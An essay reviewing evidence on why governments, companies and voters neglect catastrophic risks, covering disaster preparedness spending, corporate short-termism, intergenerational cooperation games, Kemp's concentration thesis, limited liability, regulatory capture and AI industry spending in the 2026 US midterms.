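Elections encourage neglect only if voters fail to reward prevention. To test whether voters reward it, Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They adjusted for national swings and followed each county over time, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the result.

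Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When the government raised this spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and training for firefighters, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Over the full life of the projects it funded, a dollar prevented about $15 of damage, after allowing for wear and for the interest the money could have earned. These are average returns, and an extra dollar would probably have prevented less damage if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. But there was a lot of room to spend more on preparedness. From 1985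 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. At the average return, spending one more dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

Voters' short memories don't explain the data well, because relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over the previous three years. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main problem.

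Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Some of what looks like short-sightedness may therefore be a preference for private benefits over public ones. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments.

A disaster can change people's priorities for a while. The year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, including many in areas that would gain little from it. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions may explain part of the drop,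 but hardly all of it.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes that voters are indifferent, arguing that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This is compatible with the election results, since people can favour flood defences without knowing who paid for them or changing their vote. If so, politicians might gain votes by making prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. In 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, relative to their previous result. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

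### Officials with too much to do

Politicians and their staff also have limited time. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on artificial intelligence or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, some just before the Covid-19 pandemic and others during it.

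Some officials and experts doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a global catastrophe. In late 2019, one government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because their work protects whole populations over many years, and because budget-holders treat each emergency as a freak event. An international civil servant said that colleagues responded to instructions from member states, the day's news and agencies competing for the same budget.

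But some interviewees doubted that incentives explain everything. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have time to think only about the next task. Others said that language was a problem. A health ministry that asks the treasury for money for "preparedness" will be asked what the word covers and what return to expect, and the word has no standard definition. Nathan and Hyams conclude that officials sometimes neglect catastrophic risk almost by accident.

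If that is right, small efforts can matter. One person described persuading a congressman's senior staffer to change a few words in a directive, which led to substantial funding for research on the ethics of one such risk. The congressman apparently neither understood the issue nor cared about it.

Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their sixteen interviewees, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent policymakers in general. The interviews are more useful for finding possible causes than for measuring them. Those causes are worth taking seriously because, according to the blogger FJehn (2026) in *Who shapes global risk*, officials are among the few people who could restrain the powerful institutions behind much of the danger.

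Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that neglect can reinforce itself, because each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention until governments lose the expertise to plan ahead. Sahoo offers no data, only a simulation of governments that rely on very advanced AI, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Quarterly profits

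Listed American companies publish their profits every three months, and investors compare the figures with analysts' forecasts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 executives, most of them finance chiefs, what their companies might do if they were about to miss a profit target. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

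The researchers also asked the executives about a hypothetical project with a 16 per cent return, at a company whose investors required 12 per cent. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent if the project would leave profits exactly on forecast, and at 59 per cent if it would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share. In answer to a separate question, 78 per cent said they would give up some value to keep profits smooth. Later writers sometimes misreport this figure as the share who would reject a good project to meet a target.

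Only about a tenth of the executives Graham and colleagues approached took part, and people may not act as they say they would. But the executives had little reason to invent behaviour that makes them look bad. Many thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because a missed forecast can make the share price fall sharply. In *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Rajgopal said that finance chiefs disliked the system but had to "play the game or risk losing their jobs".

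Company accounts also provide some evidence that managers hold back research spending to meet profit forecasts. Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American companies that just met their forecasts with companies that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met their forecasts, and they later produced fewer new patents. Managers of companies that just missed earned less and were more likely to leave. The comparison doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the slower growth in research spending, because stronger companies may find it easier to meet their forecasts.

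Terry also offers a reason why shareholders would tolerate such pressure. In his model, managers enjoy the prestige of running big research programmes and spend more on them than shareholders would like. Profit targets curb this spending and raise the company's value by about 1 per cent. But research also benefits other companies and their customers, so the cuts lower annual economic growth by 0.05 percentage points and leave people about 1 per cent worse off. Cuts that look short-sighted to everyone else can therefore serve a company's owners well. This part of the problem is an externality, which more patient shareholders would not remove.

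Some evidence also suggests that investors are not short-sighted. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia* reports that markets punish companies that cut research to inflate their current profits, and suggests that managers make these cuts because their pay depends on those profits. Terry finds that companies that just miss a forecast have lower share returns around the announcement. Both findings could be true if investors dislike missed forecasts as well as research cuts they recognise. In that case, boards could reduce such cuts by changing how they pay managers.

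All this evidence concerns ordinary business, not catastrophes, but safety testing probably faces the same pressure because it costs money this quarter and its benefits may come years later or never become visible. Even a patient company might spend too little on it, since limited liability means its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

### Leaving something for the next group

People who care about the future may still destroy it if they make decisions in the wrong way. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game in which each group of five players stood for a generation. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another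 would follow.

Unlike the players in Milinski's and Barrett's games, these players lost nothing by being greedy. The harm fell on later groups, who could not reward or punish earlier ones. Anyone who cared only about money would have taken 20 units.

When players decided individually, 68 per cent took ten units or fewer from the pool, which was a fair share. But in most groups, a minority took enough to exhaust it. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a pool. Two pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

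Hauser and colleagues then started 20 new games in which each player voted on how much everyone should take. The computer gave every player the median of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted to the end of their games.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of five players has a 68 per cent chance of choosing 10 units and otherwise chooses 20. If they decide individually, the pool survives only when all five choose 10, which happens 15 per cent of the time. Under median voting, with the same chances for each player, it survives when at least three choose 10, which happens 81 per cent of the time.

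Voting also increased the share of people who asked for ten units or fewer from 68 to 88 per cent, which in the same calculation brings the pool's chance of survival to 99 per cent. Many people will make a sacrifice only if others do too, and under this rule nobody could take more than anyone else.

The vote had to bind the whole group to work. In another version, three players had to accept the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare the partly binding vote with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some of the countries whose emissions mattered.

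Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment with a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups left enough for the pool to refill 17 per cent of the time without voting and 88 per cent with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23 and 85 per cent. Voting largely overcame the uncertainty about the threshold, which had ruined cooperation in Magdeburg.

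They also applied the median rule to choices people had made without a vote, to separate the effect of the rule from the change in behaviour. The table shows the share of simulated groups that left enough for the next group.

| What players knew | They decide individually | Same choices, but the median applies to all | They know they are voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact limit | 19% | 33% | 90% |
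| Only a range | 8% | 56% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from people choosing differently because they had a vote. When they knew only a range, most of it came from the rule itself, which stopped a few extreme choices from deciding the outcome.

These experiments give good reason not to infer people's values from group outcomes. Someone who saw only the empty pools might conclude that people don't care about those who come later, even though two-thirds of players had held back. But median voting still depends on enough players being willing to hold back. If only 40 per cent were, the pool would have a 32 per cent chance of surviving each vote, by my simplified calculation above.

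 The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most a dollar in the 2023 experiment.

Real elections differ from the game in ways that help explain why American voters neglect flood defences. The players voted directly on the policy, knew what it would do and had nothing else to decide. Voters in a presidential election choose between candidates who differ on hundreds of issues, and few know how much was spent on flood defences in their county. Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation fell in an earlier experiment when players elected representatives to decide for them. Whether democracy protects the future therefore depends on what people vote on and whom the result binds.

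### Do governments protect the living?

Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing catastrophes on the interests of people now alive, and they argue that governments fail to protect even their present citizens. If they are right, indifference to future generations can't be the only reason governments neglect catastrophic risk.

They estimate that the average American has a 1 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a programme that removed a thousandth of that danger would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in all. With the danger spread evenly over the decade, the programme would still be worth about $21 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Heavy discounting can make a loss in 2100 count for almost nothing, but it has much less effect on a risk that people face now.

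The result depends on the size of the risk and on whether the programme works. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, the same programme would be worth about $340 million before discounting. A finance minister may reject it because they doubt the estimates rather than because they are impatient. One person Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and would strike officials as "too far out".

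Healy and Malhotra's evidence is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Floods and storms are common, and their damage is on record. Spending on preparedness saved several times its cost within four years, and the benefits went mostly to people already alive in the country that paid, so neither indifference to future generations nor free riding between countries can explain why the government spent so little. A more likely reason is that nobody can see the damage a flood defence has prevented, so a president gets little credit for building one.

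Persuading people to care more about their descendants could still help with dangers that fall mainly on later generations. It would do less for flood defences, because voters don't reward a president for funding even the defences that protect them.

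## Is catastrophic risk produced by everyone or by a few powerful groups?

Voters who ignore flood defences bear some of the blame when the defences fail. But Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author, thinks a small number of states, armed forces and companies produce most catastrophic risk, so it is misleading to blame humanity for it.

Kemp called these organisations "agents of doom" in a 2021 article for BBC Future. The announcement by CSER, his research centre at the University of Cambridge, quoted him tracing nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". In an interview, Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he more bluntly blamed "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups", such as the fossil fuel industry, big tech and the military-industrial complex, and said that the threats were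 "not about human nature".

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses "Goliath" for a society made up of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, ultimately by violence, to control energy and labour. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of him, Kemp thinks three conditions produced the earliest Goliaths: resources that rulers could easily see, store and steal (such as grain), weapons that a few people could monopolise, and land that subjects could not easily leave. Kemp believes that such hierarchies favour people with the "dark triad" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

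The book gives human nature a larger role than the interview does. Kemp traces competition between countries and companies to human psychology, and says that the psychology behind war has not changed. The two views are compatible if many people want to dominate others but only a few hold positions that let them endanger everyone. Human nature would then be part of the cause, but institutions would determine whose ambitions put everyone at risk.

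### How few are they?

Nuclear weapons fit the thesis well. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that those stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year. The United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of all warheads, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which leaves about 1,700 for the other seven states.

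Even fewer people can order the use of nuclear weapons. In a 2026 literature review that draws heavily on Kemp, FJehn notes that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, without the consent of the four key advisers.

A country's share of the warheads doesn't measure its share of the risk, though. India and Pakistan could start a nuclear war without any decision by the United States or Russia. And the officers who nearly fired a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59 in 1962 would not have been considered powerful.

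The best-known figures on climate change come from Carbon Majors, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that the number of companies behind half of the world's fossil carbon emissions fell from 38 to 32 in five years. According to Carbon Majors (2024), 122 producers account for 72 per cent of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1751.

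States control many of these producers. State-controlled companies accounted for 57 per cent of global fossil emissions in 2024, according to *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions*. This still fits Kemp's claim that a few organisations produce the danger, but it means that reforming private companies would address less than half of these emissions.

Few companies can build the most capable AI models, because training them takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. FJehn lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the biggest. The list should also include Google DeepMind, which Kemp names among the main developers. But a company can give many others control of a model by publishing it for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does.

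### Who could start a pandemic?

No comparable count exists for engineered pandemics, since nobody knows who might try to cause one. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a mathematical model to ask whether the culprit would more likely be a lone amateur or a government. An attacker has to complete several steps, such as working out a method, testing it, avoiding capture and operating on a large enough scale. Sandberg and Nelson assume that very many actors have little power and very few have a lot. In their model, an actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest.

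A simpler version with only two kinds of actor shows how this works. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of completing any one step, and ten powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, an actor's chance of completing all of them is the product of its chances of completing each one. The table shows how many attacks would succeed on average if every actor tried once.

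| Steps needed | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors | Weak actors' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |

With five steps, the ten powerful actors cause nearly all the successful attacks, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. If new technology removes two of the steps, the weak actors succeed a hundred times as often and cause more successful attacks than the powerful ones. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their full model, and also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one matters most. If only one weak actor in a million could complete one of the steps, the 10,000 weak actors together would average at most 0.01 successes, however easy the other steps became.

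The table assumes that everyone tries, but most governments have good reason not to release a virus that would also kill their own citizens. People who want to kill everyone seem to lack the means. FJehn describes a 2023 study in which Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman looked for groups with both the will and the ability to destroy humanity and found none. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, may not have wanted human extinction. After interviewing members, the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards.

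The worst combination would be a malevolent person in charge of a powerful institution. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 report, which FJehn also discusses, gives Hitler and Stalin as examples. But a well-equipped laboratory could also cause a catastrophe by accident.

The balance could change if biological attacks became easier. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it is technically difficult. On this view, most of the risk of a deliberate attack comes from the many poorly resourced groups that might try if the technology became widely available. Sandberg and Nelson's model implies the same thing if enough of the difficult steps disappear. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the chance of a lone attacker causing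 an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent a year. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 1.5 to nearly 10 per cent.

Kemp's thesis is therefore stronger for past weapons than for possible future ones. A modified version might still hold, because the companies that made such attacks easier would share responsibility with the attackers.

### A good bet for the firm and a bad one for the world

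Few powerful people want a catastrophe, so those who, like Kemp, attribute the risk to a few powerful groups have to explain why these groups would risk one. FJehn, like Leigh, points to the fact that the profits are private while the losses fall on the public, an imbalance that limited liability increases.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion can launch a product that has a 99 per cent chance of earning it $20 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If the harm occurs, the firm goes bankrupt and its owners lose their $100 billion, but nobody can make them pay the rest. In billions of dollars, the expected results are

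Society: 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −80.2

Firm: 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = +18.8

On average, the launch costs society about $80 billion but makes the firm about $19 billion better off. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is malicious, short-sighted or mistaken about the risk. The firm would gain on average if the chance of disaster was below about 17 per cent, but society would gain only if it was below 0.2 per cent, so between those figures the owners' interests conflict with everyone else's. If the harm were $100 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $980 billion, while the firm's expected gain would stay the same.

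Kemp wants companies and states to pay for the damage they cause, which he told Wismayer would "make the economy honest again". A lawsuit after the disaster could not make the firm pay in full, because it has only $100 billion. The firm would have to pay in advance, for example through a charge equal to the expected harm. Here that would also be $100 billion, and the firm would cancel the launch. To set the charge, a regulator would have to know that the risk was 1 per cent, but the risk of a new technology may be unknown.

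Even without limited liability, political leaders can face a similar split between who gains and who bears the risk. A president who builds up a nuclear arsenal may gain prestige and votes at home, while many of the people who would die in a war live in other countries.

### What if the benefits are large?

In the example, the firm gets all the benefits of success, but customers usually gain from a new product too. If they gained $81 billion on top of the firm's $20 billion, society would roughly break even. If they gained more, the launch would be worth the risk by this calculation. Someone could therefore accept everything Kemp says about concentration and still think the companies involved do more good than harm.

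When Wismayer put the case for global capitalism to him, Kemp praised vaccines, the eradication of smallpox, low infant mortality and widespread literacy. But he thinks ordinary people got much of their share of these benefits only because unions and public health campaigners fought for it.

He also argues that large hierarchies have often made their subjects worse off. Part of his evidence comes from skeletons, which show that by the end of the Western Roman Empire people were eight centimetres shorter than if earlier trends had continued. People around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again after Rome's decline. A reader disputed this interpretation in a comment on *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), the same blogger's summary of the book. The reader quoted a historian of Rome describing research in which diets improved under the empire even as people became shorter.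 The more likely cause was disease, which spread more easily as the population grew denser and traded more. If so, the skeletons show a harmful effect of Roman prosperity and are weaker evidence that the rulers were taking everyone's food.

Häggström's point about consent is the better reply to the argument from benefits. Many of the people who would suffer the $10 trillion loss might never buy the product.

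### Who is responsible for a tonne of carbon?

When a commuter burns petrol, Carbon Majors counts the emissions against the company that produced the oil. Its figures include emissions from the companies' own operations and from burning the fuel they sell. Critics can fairly object that this makes producers responsible for consumers' choices.

Carbon Majors explains that it chose this method because its original focus was the accountability of fossil fuel producers, at a time when databases of this scale counted emissions only by country. Counting by country is equally legitimate and also shows concentration. The ten largest emitters produce over two-thirds of the world total, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Kemp, The Great Simplification's *Existential Risks*. The same tonne of emissions can thus count against a driver, an oil company and a country, and none of these figures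 measures how much of the blame each one deserves.

The figures do show where regulation could be effective. A government can regulate an oil producer more easily than millions of drivers, and drivers can choose only among the cars, trains and fuels available to them. Producers may also influence how long the world depends on their products. Gilliver (2026) reports that many of the state-owned companies with the highest emissions in 2024 later blocked a plan for phasing out fossil fuels at the COP30 climate summit. So the objection weakens Kemp's claim about who causes emissions more than his claim about who could reduce them.

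Kemp also cites surveys in which 80 per cent of people worldwide want stronger climate action and 61 per cent oppose lethal autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that the public would choose differently from the people in charge. But supporting climate action in a survey requires no sacrifice, and the American voters who rewarded relief but not flood defences show that opinions do not always affect elections. In the epilogue of his book, which the blog post *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025) reproduces in part, Kemp himself calls people who know about these dangers but vote for tax cuts "culpable".

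### Would a rival do it anyway?

A company can answer Kemp that if it stopped, a competitor would take its place. Suppose the firm in the example knows that a rival will launch the same product if it withdraws. The world then faces a 1 per cent chance of disaster either way, and the only difference is which firm earns the $20 billion. Even an owner who cared about the whole $10 trillion loss would have no reason to withdraw.

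But the danger from a firm's launch may add to the danger from its rival's. Suppose the rival will go ahead whatever the firm does, and each launch has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster. If the firm launches too, the chance of disaster rises from 1 to 1.99 per cent. That costs the world another $99 billion on average, about five times what the firm could expect to earn. So the rival's refusal to stop doesn't excuse the firm for launching too.

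Oil is somewhere in between. When one producer pumps less, the price rises and others pump more, but drivers also buy less, so competitors replace only part of the missing oil. With AI, the effect of a developer dropping out depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from the first system to reach some level of ability, a careful developer that drops out leaves a less careful one to get there first. If every powerful system brings its own risk, even a careful developer adds to the danger.

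The argument that a rival would take over applies only when a firm withdraws alone. If a law stopped all the leading companies at once, no existing rival could take their place, although new ones might appear later. Jehn thinks the problem is easier than it looks because so few organisations would have to change. Kemp also asks individuals to pledge not to work for, invest in or support any organisation that contributes significantly to global catastrophic risk. One engineer who refuses is easy to replace, but the pledge could matter if enough people with rare skills took it.

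### Would leaders risk their own families?

Limited liability protects an investor's savings, but it would not protect her life in a catastrophe that killed everyone. The firm's executives and their children would die too, so the executives seem to have a strong reason to avoid it.

Suppose an executive owns 5 per cent of the firm and would gain $1 billion if the launch succeeded, but would face a 1 per cent chance of dying if it went ahead. Even if she valued her own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the American regulators' figure for preventing a death, the risk would equal an expected loss of only $100 million. The danger would outweigh the gain only if she put that value on more than about ten lives, including her own.

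The calculation assumes the extra billion is worth as much to her as it would be to someone poor. If she is already very rich, it will hardly change her life, so money alone is a bad reason for her to take the risk. The objection somewhat weakens an explanation based purely on greed. But people also want status and power, and they may think the danger is smaller than others believe or that their rivals would handle it worse.

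In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Kemp finds this strange, since their companies were building the technology. Their example shows that people can recognise a danger to themselves and still help create it. It doesn't show whether they did so because they wanted what AI could bring them or because they feared that others would build it first.

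### How to tell the two explanations apart

Someone who blames failed coordination would stress that fear. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger says that competitive pressure around AI leads to things that are "not really in anybody's particular interest". This resembles Alexander's argument about Moloch. Kemp partly agrees, writing that the world is doomed in the long term unless it deals with what drives arms races. According to Jehn's summary, equal societies may have been better to live in but were easier for more hierarchical neighbours to conquer. If so, competition helps explain why powerful hierarchies exist.

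The two explanations still lead to different predictions, which the table states in their pure forms.

| Situation | If private gain is the main cause | If failed coordination is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty would bind every rival, with reliable inspections | Those who profit from the risk resist it | They welcome it |
| Different people take charge of one company or state | The risk falls if they do not share in the gains | They soon take the same risks |
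| A company or state no longer has any rivals | It keeps taking the risk | It slows down or stops |
| One country makes its firms pay for expected harm | Its firms stop | They want to continue for fear of foreign rivals |

The treaty test is hard to apply because companies can take the same position for different reasons. A company may oppose a treaty to protect its profits or because it doubts that inspectors would catch a cheating rival, and it may support one sincerely or because it expects the treaty never to take effect. Both predictions can also be partly right, since a firm with limited liability may face fierce competition too.

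Germany's defeat in 1945 comes close to a clearer test, because it removed a rival. The United States had begun its atomic bomb programme largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May, but the Americans still carried out the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, in July. They went ahead even though, as Kemp stresses, physicists had warned of a small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. A race with Germany cannot explain that decision. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so it still had reasons to want the bomb first.

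Kemp told Wismayer that a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans would "almost certainly" have refused to allow the test. If he is right, the danger came from who was deciding, since the jurors would have faced the same enemies as the government. But no such jury was asked, and jurors with sons fighting in the Pacific might have voted for the test.

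## How do concentrated interests influence the rules that bind them?

A concentrated interest, meaning a large stake held by a few people or organisations, can defeat a bigger stake spread over many. Legislatures can restrain a dangerous industry, but its owners can still prevail even though voters far outnumber them. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson treats a favourable law as a public good for the group that gains from it, which means members can free-ride on each other's campaigning. Each member compares the time and money that campaigning takes with their own share of the gain, which is usually tiny in a large group.

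Suppose a safety rule would cost four companies $1 billion each and save 300 million citizens $40 each. Suppose also that every $10 million either side spends on campaigning shifts the chance of the rule passing by five percentage points.

| | Companies | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 300 million |
| Stake of each | $1 billion | $40 |
| Stake of the whole group | $4 billion | $12 billion |
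| What each gains on average by spending $10 | $50 | $0.000002 |

A company that spends $10 million campaigning alone saves $50 million on average. It would rather another company paid, but it gains even if none does. The citizens could match that campaign for about three cents each, and it would be worth $600 million to them in total. But a citizen who contributes $10 gets back two millionths of a dollar, which is less than the value of the time she would need just to read the bill. So the companies campaign and the citizens don't, even though the citizens have three times as much at stake.

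Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something outsiders don't get. American farm organisations, for example, sold their members cheap insurance. His argument works less well for people who care about others. If the citizen counts everyone's savings, not just her own, her $10 is worth $600, and one such person in every 300 would be enough to pay for the campaign.

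### From lobbying to capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, which a well-organised industry can supply. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or law is made to serve those it was meant to restrain.

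One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938. He also found that American states in the 1930s tended to set higher weight limits for lorries where railways carried goods over long distances and faced less competition from road haulage.

If Stigler is right, a company that asks for regulation may simply want to burden its rivals. But a theory that can explain both support for a rule and opposition to it is hard to test. The airlines are also a poor example of lasting capture, because Congress removed their protection in 1978 over the objections of most big carriers.

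### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, had good information about the danger of its product. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected the projections that the company's scientists reported in internal documents and journals between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.2°C per decade, in line with what academic and government scientists expected. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

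In public, ExxonMobil stressed doubt about climate science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections were based on unproven models or "sheer speculation". ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and its scientists did publish much of their work. But few voters read climate journals, while the company bought advertising space in *The New York Times* to argue that the science was unsettled.

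Yang and Sandberg want groups to get better at gathering information about global dangers. In this case the information existed, and one of the organisations that held it had a financial reason to play it down. It is much harder to establish how much this affected policy. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Oil companies had lobbied against such a treaty, but senators could also have worried, without prompting, that other countries would free-ride.

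### AI money in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They spent mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

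A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. Anthropic gave $40 million to its associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, and some of the company's researchers contributed to the network's super PACs.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
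|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and binding rules for the leading developers |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Results in November | Lost all three competitive races it entered | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, came second in a Democratic primary for Congress. The table's figures for his race come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's total, from federal records, is slightly lower at $21.3 million, which is still 42 per cent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

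By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, with $4.8 million going to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Gage counts $27.9 million of super PAC spending on the side that favours light regulation and $44.4 million on the side that wants stricter rules, which includes some smaller groups funded by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Much of the money for stricter rules came from people at another AI company, and most of it did not come from small public donations. A few large donors with strong views or interests of their own therefore paid for a campaign that millions of people might have wanted but had little reason to fund. Without such donors,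 Olson's argument might lead one to expect the side that wants stricter rules to spend less, since the public is a large group whose members each have little at stake.

November's results are weak evidence about what the money achieved. Two of the smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing.

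Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

### Winning a race and changing a policy

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in a New York election, but that result did little for its policy goals. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act remained law.

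The money could still pay off if it frightened other politicians. If all 535 voting members of Congress noticed what happened to Bores, Leading the Future spent about $15,000 per member, much less than it would cost to fight even one of them in an election. Backing a safe candidate can also be worth the money if the donor wants a friendly hearing later. A network's record in elections therefore doesn't reliably show how much it influences laws.

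The warning works only if politicians believe it, and the November election results made it less believable. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that AI did not decide how most people voted, but that members of Congress will now fear the industry's super PACs less. He expects a strong federal AI law in early 2027, though the president would still have to sign it.

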